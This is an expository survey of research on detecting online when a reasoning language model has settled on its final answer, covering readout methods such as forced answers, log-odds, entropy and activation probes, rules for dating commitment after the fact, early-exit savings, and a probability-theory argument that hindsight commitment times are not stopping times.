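# Detecting a model's answer commitment online while it is still reasoning

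## Reasoning traces and the idea of a settled answer

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out extended working before it gives an answer. The working often continues after the answer has stopped changing. For example, the model may reach a number, check it twice, and then report the same number. Researchers say that the model has committed to an answer once its current answer will not change again. Anyone with the finished text can look back and find the last change. Online detection is the harder task of recognising commitment while the model is still writing, using only what it has produced so far.

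### How a reasoning model writes

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This process is the same for reasoning and answering, but models learn in training to separate the two with a format. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) describes this format as a fixed sequence: the question, a marker that opens the reasoning, the reasoning, a marker that closes it, and the answer.

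The text between the two markers is the reasoning trace, which commonly runs to more than 5,000 tokens. The closing marker, or end-of-thinking marker, has a probability at every position, just as ordinary words do. The trace ends when the software samples this marker or the token budget runs out. The answer the model then gives is its final answer, whether or not it is correct. Different models use different markers. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) studied three models, including Qwen3-14B, which puts a pair of tags around the trace, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which switches to a separate "channel" for the answer.

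Most studies divide the trace into steps larger than a token, but they define a step differently. Scalena and colleagues split the text into sentences, as do Liu and Wang (2025) in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*. Other groups use paragraphs or single lines. The choice limits how precisely a study can time a change of answer, since a study that works in sentences cannot locate the change within a sentence.

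### Why the trace runs on

Training is part of the explanation. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained an early reasoning model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. The model was rewarded for a correct final answer and for putting its working between the markers, but it was not penalized for length. During training, its responses grew steadily longer, and at one point it began using the word "wait" much more often. Developers can add a length penalty, but Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that this typically means retraining each model.

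Liu and Wang found that the end-of-thinking marker often ranked among the ten most probable next tokens at the end of a sentence, but that words such as "wait" or "but" tended to rank higher. In one of their examples, a school word problem, Carlos pays $90 to plant a lemon tree. It will bear 7 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each, and will cost $3 a year to look after. The task is to find how many years it will take before he starts earning money. The model calculated a yearly surplus of $7.50 and divided 90 by 7.5 to get 12. It then wrote "Wait", repeated the calculation, and answered 12, having used 439 tokens.

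This pattern is common, at least in mathematics. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and had another language model mark each place where a candidate answer appeared. Human raters accepted 94% of a sample of 426 marks. The text after the first candidate took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Over 90% of the passages between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports a similar but smaller result. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, the checks repaired only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting.

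Min and colleagues estimated that, across five models, 41% to 52% of tokens come after the trace first reaches its final answer. This probably overstates how long the answer is settled, because a trace can reach its final answer, leave it and come back. When the answer settles also depends on the task. Liu and Wang made a 32-billion-parameter model answer after every sentence of its reasoning. Its answer typically settled almost at once on simple factual questions, but only about 90% of the way through the trace on graduate-level science questions and problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest.

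### Four ways to read the current answer

An answer appears at only some points in a trace, so researchers need a way to read one out at the steps in between. Four readout methods recur in this literature.

The most direct method is the forced answer. The researcher cuts the trace at some step, appends the end-of-thinking marker, and makes the model answer at once. In the lemon-tree case, cutting the trace straight after the division gives 12. Scalena and colleagues also add a phrase that introduces the final answer, and take the most probable continuation. The method works for almost any question with a checkable answer, but it takes a lot of computation, since a trace of *n* sentences needs *n* + 1 forced answers, including the one given with no working. It also interferes with what it measures because, as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge, the added phrase pushes the model towards an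 answer when it might have gone on deliberating.

If the possible answers can be listed in advance, the log-odds between them give a finer reading. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, used yes-or-no questions. At each token they computed the probability that the model would continue with "yes" as its answer, and the probability that it would continue with "no", and took

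δ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

A δ of zero means an even split. A δ of 2 means that "yes" holds about 88% of the probability shared between the two answers, since 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88, and −2 means the same for "no". A forced answer of "yes" would look identical at 51% and at 99%, whereas δ would differ. However, δ depends on how the researcher words the listed answers. When Zhang and colleagues compared scores for the bare word with scores for the complete answer line, the same answer scored higher under both wordings in 89% to 100% of cases, depending on the prompt.

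The entropy of the forced answer measures how widely the model's probability is spread over possible answers, without regard to which one leads:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of answer *i*. For a question with four options, H is 1.39 (in natural-log units) when each has 25%, and 0.17 when one has 97% and the others 1% each. Wang and colleagues use a cheaper version. They append the end-of-thinking marker and take the entropy of the single token that would follow, which costs about as much as generating one extra token. A small second model can even do the reading when the first model's probabilities are out of reach; they monitored Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in this way with a 4-billion-parameter model.

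Low entropy does not identify the answer, however. H is the same whether the 97% is on option A or option C, so comparing two readings of H would not reveal a switch between them. Similarly, readouts that use only one token cannot distinguish numbers that begin with the same token. In one trace described by Scalena and colleagues, the final answer was 49 and earlier candidates included 420 and 406, all of which began with the token "4". They found such collisions in roughly 9% of traces and discarded those traces.

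The fourth readout, the activation probe, uses the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from these numbers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on traces cut at random points to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. Probes that used one token's activations did little better than chance, but probes that pooled the activations of all the tokens so far did well. On a question about the meaning of the phrase "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written its first reasoning step, though the model then worked through all four options three times.

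A probe adds very little computation, but it needs access to the model's internals and must be trained on finished traces. Even when a probe can read information from a model's activations, the model may not use that information. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that recovered the carried digits in addition problems from a model's activations. When Dalton altered the activations to change a carry, the answer changed as arithmetic predicts in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs. Dalton acknowledges that the interventions may have targeted the wrong place.

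### The correct, the final and the current answer

All four readouts concern the model's current preference, meaning the answer it favours at a given step. This is easy to confuse with the final answer, which does not exist until the trace ends, and with the correct answer, which depends only on the question. In the lemon tree example, the model's current preference after the division was 12, which was also its final answer. But twelve years of surplus only repay the $90, so on a literal reading Carlos first earns money in the thirteenth year, and the model had arguably settled on a wrong answer.

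Commitment relates a model's current preference to its final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In one task, Zhang and colleagues asked a 4-billion-parameter model whether one sum was larger than another. It got 10 of 64 questions wrong, and in 8 of those 10 the log-odds settled on the wrong answer an average of about 19 tokens before the model wrote it. A monitor that detects commitment perfectly would flag these traces along with the correct ones.

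The reverse case, a strong preference that does not last, is more troublesome for a monitor. Boppana and colleagues describe a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The trace initially followed the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, a difference between the two versions came up in the text, and both the written reasoning and the probe switched to another answer. At step 37, there would have been good grounds for declaring the answer settled. The probe was confidently wrong even though it had been trained to predict the final answer, not just the answer the model would give at that point, which is all a forced answer shows.

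The distinction also affects how to read published results. Liu and Wang tested a rule that ends the reasoning once the forced answer has repeated several times. On simple factual questions, it raised the accuracy of one 32-billion-parameter model from 35.0% to 38.4%, so some of the answers it returned must have differed from those the model gave at full length. The rule helps someone who wants correct answers with less computation, but for someone who wants to know when the model has committed, each trace where the answers differed is a false alarm, because the answer would have changed had the trace continued.

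### What a live flag is for

The first use of a live flag is to save tokens through early exit, which means stopping the reasoning before the model would have ended it and taking the answer it gives at that point. Identifying the commitment point afterwards doesn't help, because the model has already generated the tokens. The savings can be large but vary. Wang and colleagues cut token use by 12% to 22% on two sets of competition mathematics problems without losing accuracy. With DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, Boppana and colleagues stopped the trace when their probe reached 95% confidence, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. However, Min and colleagues point out that people also read traces as explanations, and the answer may be ready while the argument for it is still half finished.

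The second use is to identify which part of the text could still have changed the answer, which matters to anyone who reads a trace to oversee the model. Scalena and colleagues tested this on finished traces from gpt-oss-20b by finding the point in each trace where the model committed to its answer, then changing some of the numbers in the text. When they cut the trace at that point and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after that point, the model did so in 95% of runs. With 50% of the numbers changed, the rates were 27% and 72%, respectively.

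The comparison is somewhat biased towards their conclusion that the later text has little influence, because the model still had the undamaged early working when the later numbers were wrong, but had no undamaged working to use in the other condition. At the higher level of corruption, damage to the later text changed the answer in more than a quarter of runs. Commitment therefore means that the answer did not change as the trace actually unfolded, even if different later text could have changed it.

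Both uses require flagging commitment while the trace is still growing, when a monitor has only the prefix (the question and the steps written so far) and any probabilities or activations the model computed along the way. Whether the model has committed depends on steps it has not yet written. Zhang and colleagues caution that they dated commitment retrospectively, and a simple live rule they tried, based on the same log-odds, often stopped too early. Can any monitor detect commitment from the prefix alone, and if so, with what delay and how often wrongly?

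## Ways to date commitment on a finished trace

Once a trace has ended, a researcher can read out the model's current answer at every step, then use a rule to choose the step where commitment began. Most studies use one of two rules. Under the last-change rule, commitment begins where the answer stops changing. Under the largest-jump rule, it begins where the model's confidence rose most. The two dates can differ by half the length of the trace, and either can change if the researcher reads out the answer in a different way.

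### The last change and the largest jump

Zhang and colleagues use a strict form of the last-change rule. Their readout is the log-odds δₜ between "yes" and "no" at token t. Write aₜ for the answer that δₜ favours and A for the final answer. Write O for the answer onset, the first token at which a parser (a program that looks for an answer in the expected format) can tell what the answer is. For a chosen margin γ, the commitment time is

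C = min { t < O : aₜ = A, |δₜ| ≥ γ, and aₛ = A for every s with t ≤ s < O }.

C is the first token at which the log-odds favour the model's eventual answer by at least γ and after which they never favour the other one. Zhang and colleagues set γ = 2, or about 88% confidence. The margin applies only at token C, so the log-odds can later fall almost to zero without affecting the date, provided they do not change sign. The lead, L = O − C, is the number of tokens by which commitment precedes the visible answer.

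Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) omit the margin in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They force an answer after every sentence, which gives a series A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, and find the last i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁. Commitment begins at the next sentence, or before the first one if the answer never changed. This method always gives a date, because no later answer can contradict the last one. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies it to agents that choose between moving left, right, up and down, and obtains a date for all 1,276 decisions. Only 753 of those decisions have written reasoning with a concluding sentence that names the chosen move and no other move named later.

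Scalena and colleagues use the largest-jump rule. They force an answer after each sentence i, record the model's confidence pᵢ, and take

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, B = the i from 1 to n at which Δᵢ is largest.

They call sentence B the commitment boundary. The formula does not require the answer to stay the same afterwards, and it sets no minimum size for the jump, so every trace has a boundary. Scalena and colleagues found that, in all their traces, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its value with no reasoning and its value with the full trace. The main text of their paper defines pᵢ as the highest probability the model gives to any answer, but an appendix defines it as the probability of the first token of the final answer.

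The following invented trace shows how much these choices matter. The model gets a yes-or-no question, writes ten steps, and answers "yes". Step 0 is the reading taken before any reasoning.

| Step | P(yes) | δ | Change in P(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.85 | |
| 1 | 0.35 | −0.62 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.85 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −1.10 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.39 | +0.55 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
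| 6 | 0.40 | −0.41 | −0.30 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.41 | +0.20 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 2.20 | +0.20 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 3.48 | +0.07 |

If pᵢ is the probability of the final answer, the largest jump comes at step 4. But "no" is briefly the more probable answer again at step 6, so the last-change rule dates commitment to step 7 without a margin and step 9 with γ = 2. If pᵢ is instead the probability of the most probable answer at each step, confidence at step 3 is 0.75 (in "no"), the rise at step 4 is only 0.05, and the largest jump moves to step 9.

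Whether the dip at step 6 should count is a matter of judgement. Datta and colleagues found about three brief reversals per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions. They smooth these out by accepting a new answer only after it has held for k steps in a row. On the invented trace, k = 2 removes the dip and gives step 5, while k = 3 gives step 9. If commitment literally means that the current answer will not change again, the right date is step 7. The margin also requires confidence, and the largest jump marks the step that moved the model most, which may come before or after the last change.

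### How early the two rules place commitment

Zhang and colleagues applied their rule to 352 short traces from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. In three of the four conditions, the model had to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even. It filled in a five-line template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and the verdict. These conditions differed in the wording of the prompt or of the verdict. In the fourth, the model compared two sums.

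The average lead was 17 to 20 tokens for the even-or-odd questions, where the verdict came after 41 to 54 tokens. For the comparisons it was 31 tokens out of about 37, so the model committed after about 6 tokens on average. Raising γ from 2 to 8 still left average leads of 14 to 21 tokens.

These averages are less impressive than they look. The median lead on the even-or-odd questions was only 9 or 10 tokens, so a minority of long leads pulls the average up. Part of the lead also comes from the template. Once the model has written "even" on the fourth line, any reader knows that the fifth will be "yes", but the parser does not register an answer until the fifth line, so the lead includes the distance between those two words.

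A rerun with stricter templates supports this reading. The average lead fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens on the even-or-odd questions, which is hardly longer than a label such as "Verdict:", and to 13.7 tokens on the comparisons. Unreadable answers cannot explain the drop, since the parser read every answer in both runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the template and caution against treating any particular number of tokens as a property of the model.

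Scalena and colleagues studied longer and freer traces from three models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. The average position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the problem set. Across problem sets, it fell after 13% to 23% of the trace for Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

These percentages cover only some of the traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. A model that can answer at once has often committed before its first sentence, so these filters remove many of the earliest commitment dates. The researchers also dropped traces where two different answers began with the same token, which removed 57% of gemma's traces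 on the 2025 AIME problems.

In their corruption test, changing numbers after the boundary did far less damage than changing numbers before it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) gives a reason for caution in treating this result as independent support for the dates. Garcia gave a 3-billion-parameter model worked solutions to school maths problems, with the last third of each corrupted. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solution ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line. In another test, correct working ended with a wrong answer line, and the accuracy of several 7-billion-parameter models dropped to zero or close to it because they largely copied the written answer.

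A similar problem could have affected the test by Scalena and colleagues. The text after the boundary may repeat the answer several times, and changing a fifth of its numbers would leave most of the repetitions intact. A model that copied one of them would seem to have finished its reasoning earlier. It is unclear how much this matters for gpt-oss-20b, which Garcia did not test. The effect shrinks as models get larger, and a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong answer line in only about 1% of cases.

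### Where the answer settles early, and where it settles late

Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B often commits to an answer very early. Averaged over their four kinds of task, the forced answer changed in only 32% of queries. In the other 68%, the model gave the same answer at every step, starting before it had done any reasoning. The model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change of answer.

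The average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. When the model had to choose a tool from a list, its choice almost never changed. On multiple-choice questions, its answer never changed in about half of cases. These results do not conflict with the later boundaries that Scalena and colleagues report for gpt-oss-20b, because their filters would have removed many of the traces in which the answer never changed.

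*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) measures how early Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, settles on its wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option was already ahead halfway through the reasoning and was still ahead at every later checkpoint. The checkpoints were only at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the trace, so the method would miss a change of answer that was reversed before the next checkpoint. It therefore probably tends to date commitment too early.

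The clearest evidence of late commitment comes from addition. Besides the work on carried digits, Dalton collected traces for 77 problems with four-digit or six-digit numbers from three successive training stages of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each version then had to answer from every partial trace, including those written by the other two. Dalton's rule dates commitment to the first point from which every later forced answer is correct. Halfway through the trace, between 0% and 18.8% of cases had reached that point, depending on the length of the numbers, which version wrote the trace and which one answered. At 80% of the trace, only 0% to 44.4% had reached it.

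Part of the lateness comes from the rule requiring a correct answer, whereas the other rules require only that the answer match the final one. A trace that settles early on a wrong sum therefore never counts as committed. Even at the end of the trace, the share that met the standard ranged from 40.0% to 84.4%.

Forcing an answer partway through a trace may make commitment look later than it is. Dalton found that models could often give the right sum before any reasoning, but became much worse at it once they started working it out, and recovered only near the end. It would be odd for a model to lose an answer because it had started to calculate it. Dalton suggests that cutting a trace off mid-calculation pulls the model towards whatever partial result it was handling, even if it still has the information needed for the full answer.

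### Answers that appear only if the model continues

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, tested this directly by comparing the usual forced answer with free continuation, in which the model carries on writing from the cut, on the same partial trace. They sampled eight continuations from each cut and counted how many reached the correct answer. Sampling is essential because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, if the software always picks the most probable token, a continuation reproduces the rest of the original trace and the answer can never differ.

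Wang and Zhu cut Qwen3-32B's thinking-mode traces for 500 competition maths problems after the first 10%, then either let the model continue freely or forced it to answer immediately. At least three-quarters of the continuations were correct on 70% of the problems, while the forced answer was correct on only 34%. On 208 problems, the model recovered the answer when it continued freely but not when it was forced to answer. Asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, it reached −50 in all eight continuations, but its forced answer was 50, even when they cut the trace at 80%. Another problem was to find the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), where f(x) = 2ˣ. All eight continuations gave 256, but the forced answer was 4, the intermediate value f(f(1)).

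Wang and Zhu express the effect of forcing as an inequality. Let P_free be the probability of each answer under free continuation and P_forced its probability after the added phrase. Then, for the correct answer c,

P_free(c) − P_forced(c) ≤ d(P_free, P_forced),

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of answers. For example, if the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 under free continuation and 0.3 under forcing, the phrase has shifted at least 0.6 of the probability. The inequality follows at once from the definition of d, but it puts a number on how far the readout disturbs what it is meant to measure. The disturbance fades as the trace nears its end. By 70% of the way through, the gap was under 5 percentage points.

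The evidence doesn't establish Wang and Zhu's interpretation that the model knows the answer before it can say it. When the model continues freely from the 10% mark, it still has most of the reasoning left in which to work out the answer. The same model solves 82% of these problems from the question alone, so a high success rate from a 10% prefix may show only that the problems are easy for it. The earliest cut was at 10%, so there is no comparison with an empty prefix, which could distinguish the two explanations. Wang and Zhu also found that replacing 30% of the prefix tokens with random ones lowered the success rate by just 2.8 points. They take this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but one would equally expect this result if the prefix hardly mattered.

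One method dates commitment to the first checkpoint at which enough continuations are correct, which for the model tested is on average a quarter of the way through the trace. This standard is looser than the last-change rule because agreement among continuations can decline later, as it did here, from 81% halfway through the trace to 68% at the 90% mark. The date therefore marks when the model could first reach the answer often enough to meet the threshold, but the model may not yet have settled on it.

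### Is the change abrupt?

Scalena and colleagues describe commitment as a sharp transition that often takes a single sentence. Lining up many traces at their commitment boundaries and averaging the confidence curves would not test this, because the average would look sharp even if the change were gradual.

Suppose that confidence moves at random, with 100 independent increments per trace drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, so that no point in a trace is special. The largest increment in each trace still averages about 2.5 standard deviations. If the traces are aligned at their largest increments, the average increment everywhere else is about −0.025 standard deviations, because the other 99 have to offset the largest one. The averaged curve is almost flat before and after the alignment point, with a steep rise there that comes entirely from the alignment.

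Comparing the largest increment with the second largest in the same trace avoids this problem. In the random example of 100 increments, the second largest averages about 2.15 standard deviations, so the ratio is near 1.2. With 20 increments, it is about 1.3. In the invented ten-step trace, the ratio is 0.55 / 0.20, or 2.75. Scalena and colleagues measured a median ratio of 4.6 across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.3 to 4.9. Noise with more extreme values would produce a higher ratio than the random example, but even the Cauchy distribution, whose extremes are so large that it has no mean, gives a median of only about 2.

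The abrupt rises seem to be real for this model and these problems, and the filters alone probably didn't produce this result. The filters ensure that confidence rises by a large amount in total, but a steady climb adds the same small amount to every increment, which brings the ratio closer to 1. The result doesn't cover traces in which the model was confident from the start, because the filters exclude them.

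Scalena and colleagues also find that most of their confidence readings lie close to the starting or final level. This is weaker evidence, because probabilities tend to cluster this way even when the underlying change is gradual. For example, if the log-odds rise evenly from −10 to 10, the probability is between 0.1 and 0.9 for only 22% of that range.

How abrupt a rise looks also depends on the unit of measurement. A rise between the end of one sentence and the end of the next could be a smooth climb over 20 or 30 tokens. The model may also have first written the answer in that sentence, and can then copy it when forced to answer. When Zhang and colleagues took readings at every token, the favoured answer on the even-or-odd questions changed between 2.4 and 6.6 times per trace on average, depending on the condition. A model with two regimes and one switch would fit those traces only roughly.

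### Later reports and earlier choices

Even when every rule gives the same date, the model may not have made a decision then. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) examines how researchers infer hidden choices from what a model reports afterwards. Suppose a user asks a model to choose a number between 1 and 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks which number it chose, and it replies "7". This reply doesn't show that the model had already chosen 7 when it replied "DONE".

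If the game is repeated many times, with the software always picking the most probable token until the last question and sampling at random only for the last reply, the replies may differ between runs. But every run contains the same text up to the last question, so the model was in the same state each time, and no run can have held a different secret number from the others. The difference arose when the software sampled the reply. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it. The same mistake is possible without any randomness, because the question adds text to the context and changes the state from which the model answers.

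A forced answer is a report of this kind, because the added text puts the model in a state that the original run never reached at that step. If the forced answer at step 4 is "yes", the model would output "yes" if stopped there, which is what matters for early exit. But the uninterrupted model may not have committed to "yes" by step 4. Asking the model afterwards when it committed to an answer would be even weaker evidence. Shkolnikov accepts that models may hold such information internally, and points to work that reads and alters their activations as the kind of evidence that could show it.

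## Why a time fixed in hindsight is not a stopping time

All the rules above use a finished trace to determine when the model committed to an answer. A monitor can't apply them while the model is writing, because each one depends on something that happens later. In probability theory, a stopping time is one that an observer can recognize when it arrives, using only what has happened so far, so the commitment times these rules define are not stopping times. A monitor can still estimate the probability that the model has already committed.

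### What the monitor has observed

A filtration describes the information available at each step, on the assumption that nothing is forgotten. For a monitor that reads forced answers, the information at step 6 is the question and the answers up to step 6. A monitor that also reads activations has a larger filtration. If Xₜ stands for everything the monitor observes at step t, then

Fₜ = σ(X₁, …, Xₜ),

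where σ(X₁, …, Xₜ) is the collection of all events whose occurrence one can decide from the observations up to step t. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, uses this notation for monitoring deployed models, with each Xₜ a complete exchange between model and user.

A stopping time is a time T, which may vary from trace to trace, whose arrival the monitor can always recognise. The standard definition, which Nikeghbali (2006), in *An essay on the general theory of stochastic processes*, states for continuous time, is

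{T ≤ t} ∈ Fₜ for every t.

T is a stopping time if, at every step t, a monitor can tell from the observations so far whether T has happened. It doesn't have to predict T in advance. The end of the trace is a stopping time because the monitor detects the end-of-thinking marker when it appears. The answer onset that Zhang and colleagues use is also a stopping time, because their parser reads only the text so far. The time at which a live monitor raises an alarm must be one too.

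### Two traces with the same first six answers

Suppose a monitor reads the model's current answer after every step of two eight-step traces.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trace | A | B | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Second trace | A | B | A | A | A | A | B | B |

Under the last-change rule without a margin, the commitment time C is step 3 in the first trace and step 7 in the second. If C were a stopping time, the first six answers would determine whether C ≤ 6. Those answers are identical in the two traces, so C ≤ 6 would have to be true of both or neither. It is true only of the first, so C is not a stopping time.

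Reading more than the answers helps only if the two traces differ in the other data the monitor reads. When the software samples tokens at random, it can produce the same six steps twice and then draw different tokens at step 7. The text and activations up to step 6 would then match too, and the proof would still hold, because it needs only one prefix with two possible continuations that give different verdicts. A seventh A would not be enough either, because the eighth answer could still be B.

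At step 6, the observations don't yet show whether the model has committed, but if it has, it must have done so at step 3, where the current run of As began. Probabilists call such a time honest, meaning that if it has already occurred, the observations so far determine when. Nikeghbali quotes the mathematician Paul-André Meyer, who compared such a time to the ideal moment to sell a share, which every speculator looks for and never finds.

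Kardaras (2012), in *On the characterisation of honest times that avoid all stopping times*, studies an extreme case in continuous time, in which any alarm rule has zero probability of going off exactly at the honest time. The standard example is the peak of a price that is a fair bet at every moment, moves without jumps and eventually falls to zero. Even so, the probability that the peak is still to come is the current price divided by the highest price so far. If the price has been as high as 4 and is now 1, it has a 25% chance of setting a new high. A reasoning trace moves in discrete steps, so an alarm can coincide with commitment by luck, but not reliably.

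### Where each definition uses the future

Zhang and colleagues' definition depends on two facts about the future, the final answer and the absence of later reversals. Dropping the explicit mention of the final answer wouldn't remove this dependence. Datta and colleagues' rule uses only the last change, but nobody can identify a change as the last until the trace has ended.

The largest-jump rule takes a maximum over the whole trace, so a later step can change which boundary it picks. In the invented ten-step trace, the probability of "yes" rose by 0.55 at step 4, the largest jump so far, and had fallen back to 0.40 by step 6. If the probability then rose to 0.97 at step 7, that jump of 0.57 would move the boundary from step 4 to step 7.

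The version that tracks the probability of the final answer also depends on which answer the model will give, which is unknown while it is still reasoning. At step 6, the candidate is step 4 if the model is going to answer "yes", but step 6, where the probability of "no" rose by 0.30, if it is going to answer "no". Because the candidate depends on the future answer, this version is not even an honest time.

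Some thresholds also depend on the end of the trace. Scalena and colleagues label a step as a guess if its confidence exceeds

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀),

which is halfway between the first and last confidence readings. Suppose p₀ is 0.20 and the confidence at step 10 is 0.55. If the trace ends at 0.80, the threshold is 0.50 and step 10 counts as a guess. If it ends at 1.00, the threshold is 0.60 and the same step does not.

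A position expressed as a percentage of a trace also depends on the trace's final length. Sentence 30 is 75% of the way through a 40-sentence trace but only 30% of the way through a 100-sentence one. As a baseline for their probes, Scalena and colleagues cut each trace at a fixed fraction of its length, between 50% and 95%. This is easy to simulate on finished traces, but a live system would need the final length in advance.

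The dependence on hindsight can be less obvious. Zhang and colleagues also tuned some live rules on finished traces, and the selected rules wait until "progress" reaches a minimum value, set between 0.35 and 0.75. In their plots, progress is the current position divided by the position where the answer begins. A live rule couldn't compute that ratio exactly because the answer hasn't begun yet. It could estimate the ratio well for answers that fill in a fixed five-line template, but free-form reasoning has no such template to base an estimate on.

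### Crossing a fixed threshold

The first time a reading crosses a threshold chosen in advance is a stopping time. Let pₜ be the probability of whichever answer is currently ahead, and let

T = min { t : pₜ ≥ 0.80 }.

To decide whether T ≤ t, the monitor only has to check whether any reading up to step t has reached 0.80. In the invented trace, this first happens at step 4, so T = 4 whatever the later readings are.

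T can be a stopping time and still be a poor estimate of commitment. In the same trace, the last change comes at step 7, so an alarm at step 4 is a false alarm.

Nikeghbali gives a general version of this result, the début theorem. It states that the first entry into a set is a stopping time if past and present observations are enough to check membership. The proof is difficult in continuous time but immediate for discrete steps. The converse also holds, so every stopping time is the first entry into some such set. However elaborate its calculations, a monitor amounts to a rule fixed in advance about which prefixes trigger an alarm. Xie writes the alarm time as

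τ = min { t ≥ 1 : Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b },

where Zₜ is the score being monitored, Wₜ is a statistic computed from the scores so far, and b is a threshold chosen to limit false alarms. (This τ is an alarm time, unlike the confidence threshold above.)

### When the prompt already fixes the trace

Whether a time is a stopping time depends on the filtration. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the prompt and the model together determine the whole trace, including the commitment time. For an observer who has all the information that follows from the prompt, the commitment time is a known constant, which is always a stopping time.

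However, learning that constant requires running the model to the end of the trace, which uses the computation that early exit was supposed to save. The same is true of random sampling if the monitor has the random seed. For a practical monitor, the filtration should therefore contain what the monitor has observed or computed by step t, not everything that follows logically from it.

Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main experiments, so each prompt had only one possible trace. The two-trace argument still applies to a monitor that reads only the answers or the log-odds, because two questions can produce the same readings for six steps and different readings after that. A probability of 88% would then mean that 88% of traces with similar readings end in a given way, not that the model itself had a 12% chance of doing something else.

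Adding information can turn any random time into a stopping time. Nikeghbali describes a construction called progressive enlargement, which expands the filtration just enough for the observer to recognise the time when it arrives. For commitment, this would mean alerting the monitor as soon as the model had changed its answer for the last time.

### The probability that commitment has already happened

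Without that information, the monitor can at best work with a conditional probability. Under the last-change rule, C ≤ t means that the answer never changes after step t. If aₜ is the current answer and n is the last step, the probability is

πₜ = P(C ≤ t | Fₜ) = P(aₜ = aₜ₊₁ = … = aₙ | Fₜ).

Suppose the answer has a 5% chance of changing at each remaining step, independently of everything before. With two steps left, πₜ is 0.95², or about 90%. With 20 left, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The same run of identical answers can therefore be strong or weak evidence of commitment, depending on how much of the trace remains. In practice, a long run may also suggest that changes have become rarer, which would raise the estimate.

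du Toit, Peskir and Shiryaev (2007), in *Predicting the Last Zero of Brownian Motion with Drift*, solve a continuous version of this problem. Brownian motion is a random path without jumps, and drift gives it a steady average trend. If the path represents the log-odds between two answers, its last zero is the last time the lead could change hands. The task is to choose a stopping time as close as possible to that last zero, on average, over a period of known length.

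Their method starts from an identity that is easiest to see in discrete steps. For an alarm at step τ,

|C − τ| = C + Σ (2·1[C ≤ t] − 1), summed over t = 0, …, τ − 1,

where 1[C ≤ t] equals 1 if commitment has happened by step t and 0 otherwise. In the first of the two traces, C is 3. An alarm at step 5 gives three terms of −1 and two of +1, so the right-hand side is 3 − 3 + 2 = 2, which is the correct delay.

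The monitor can't observe 1[C ≤ t]. But it does know at step t whether it has already raised the alarm, so πₜ can replace the unknown term when taking the average:

E|C − τ| = E[C] + E[Σ (2πₜ − 1)].

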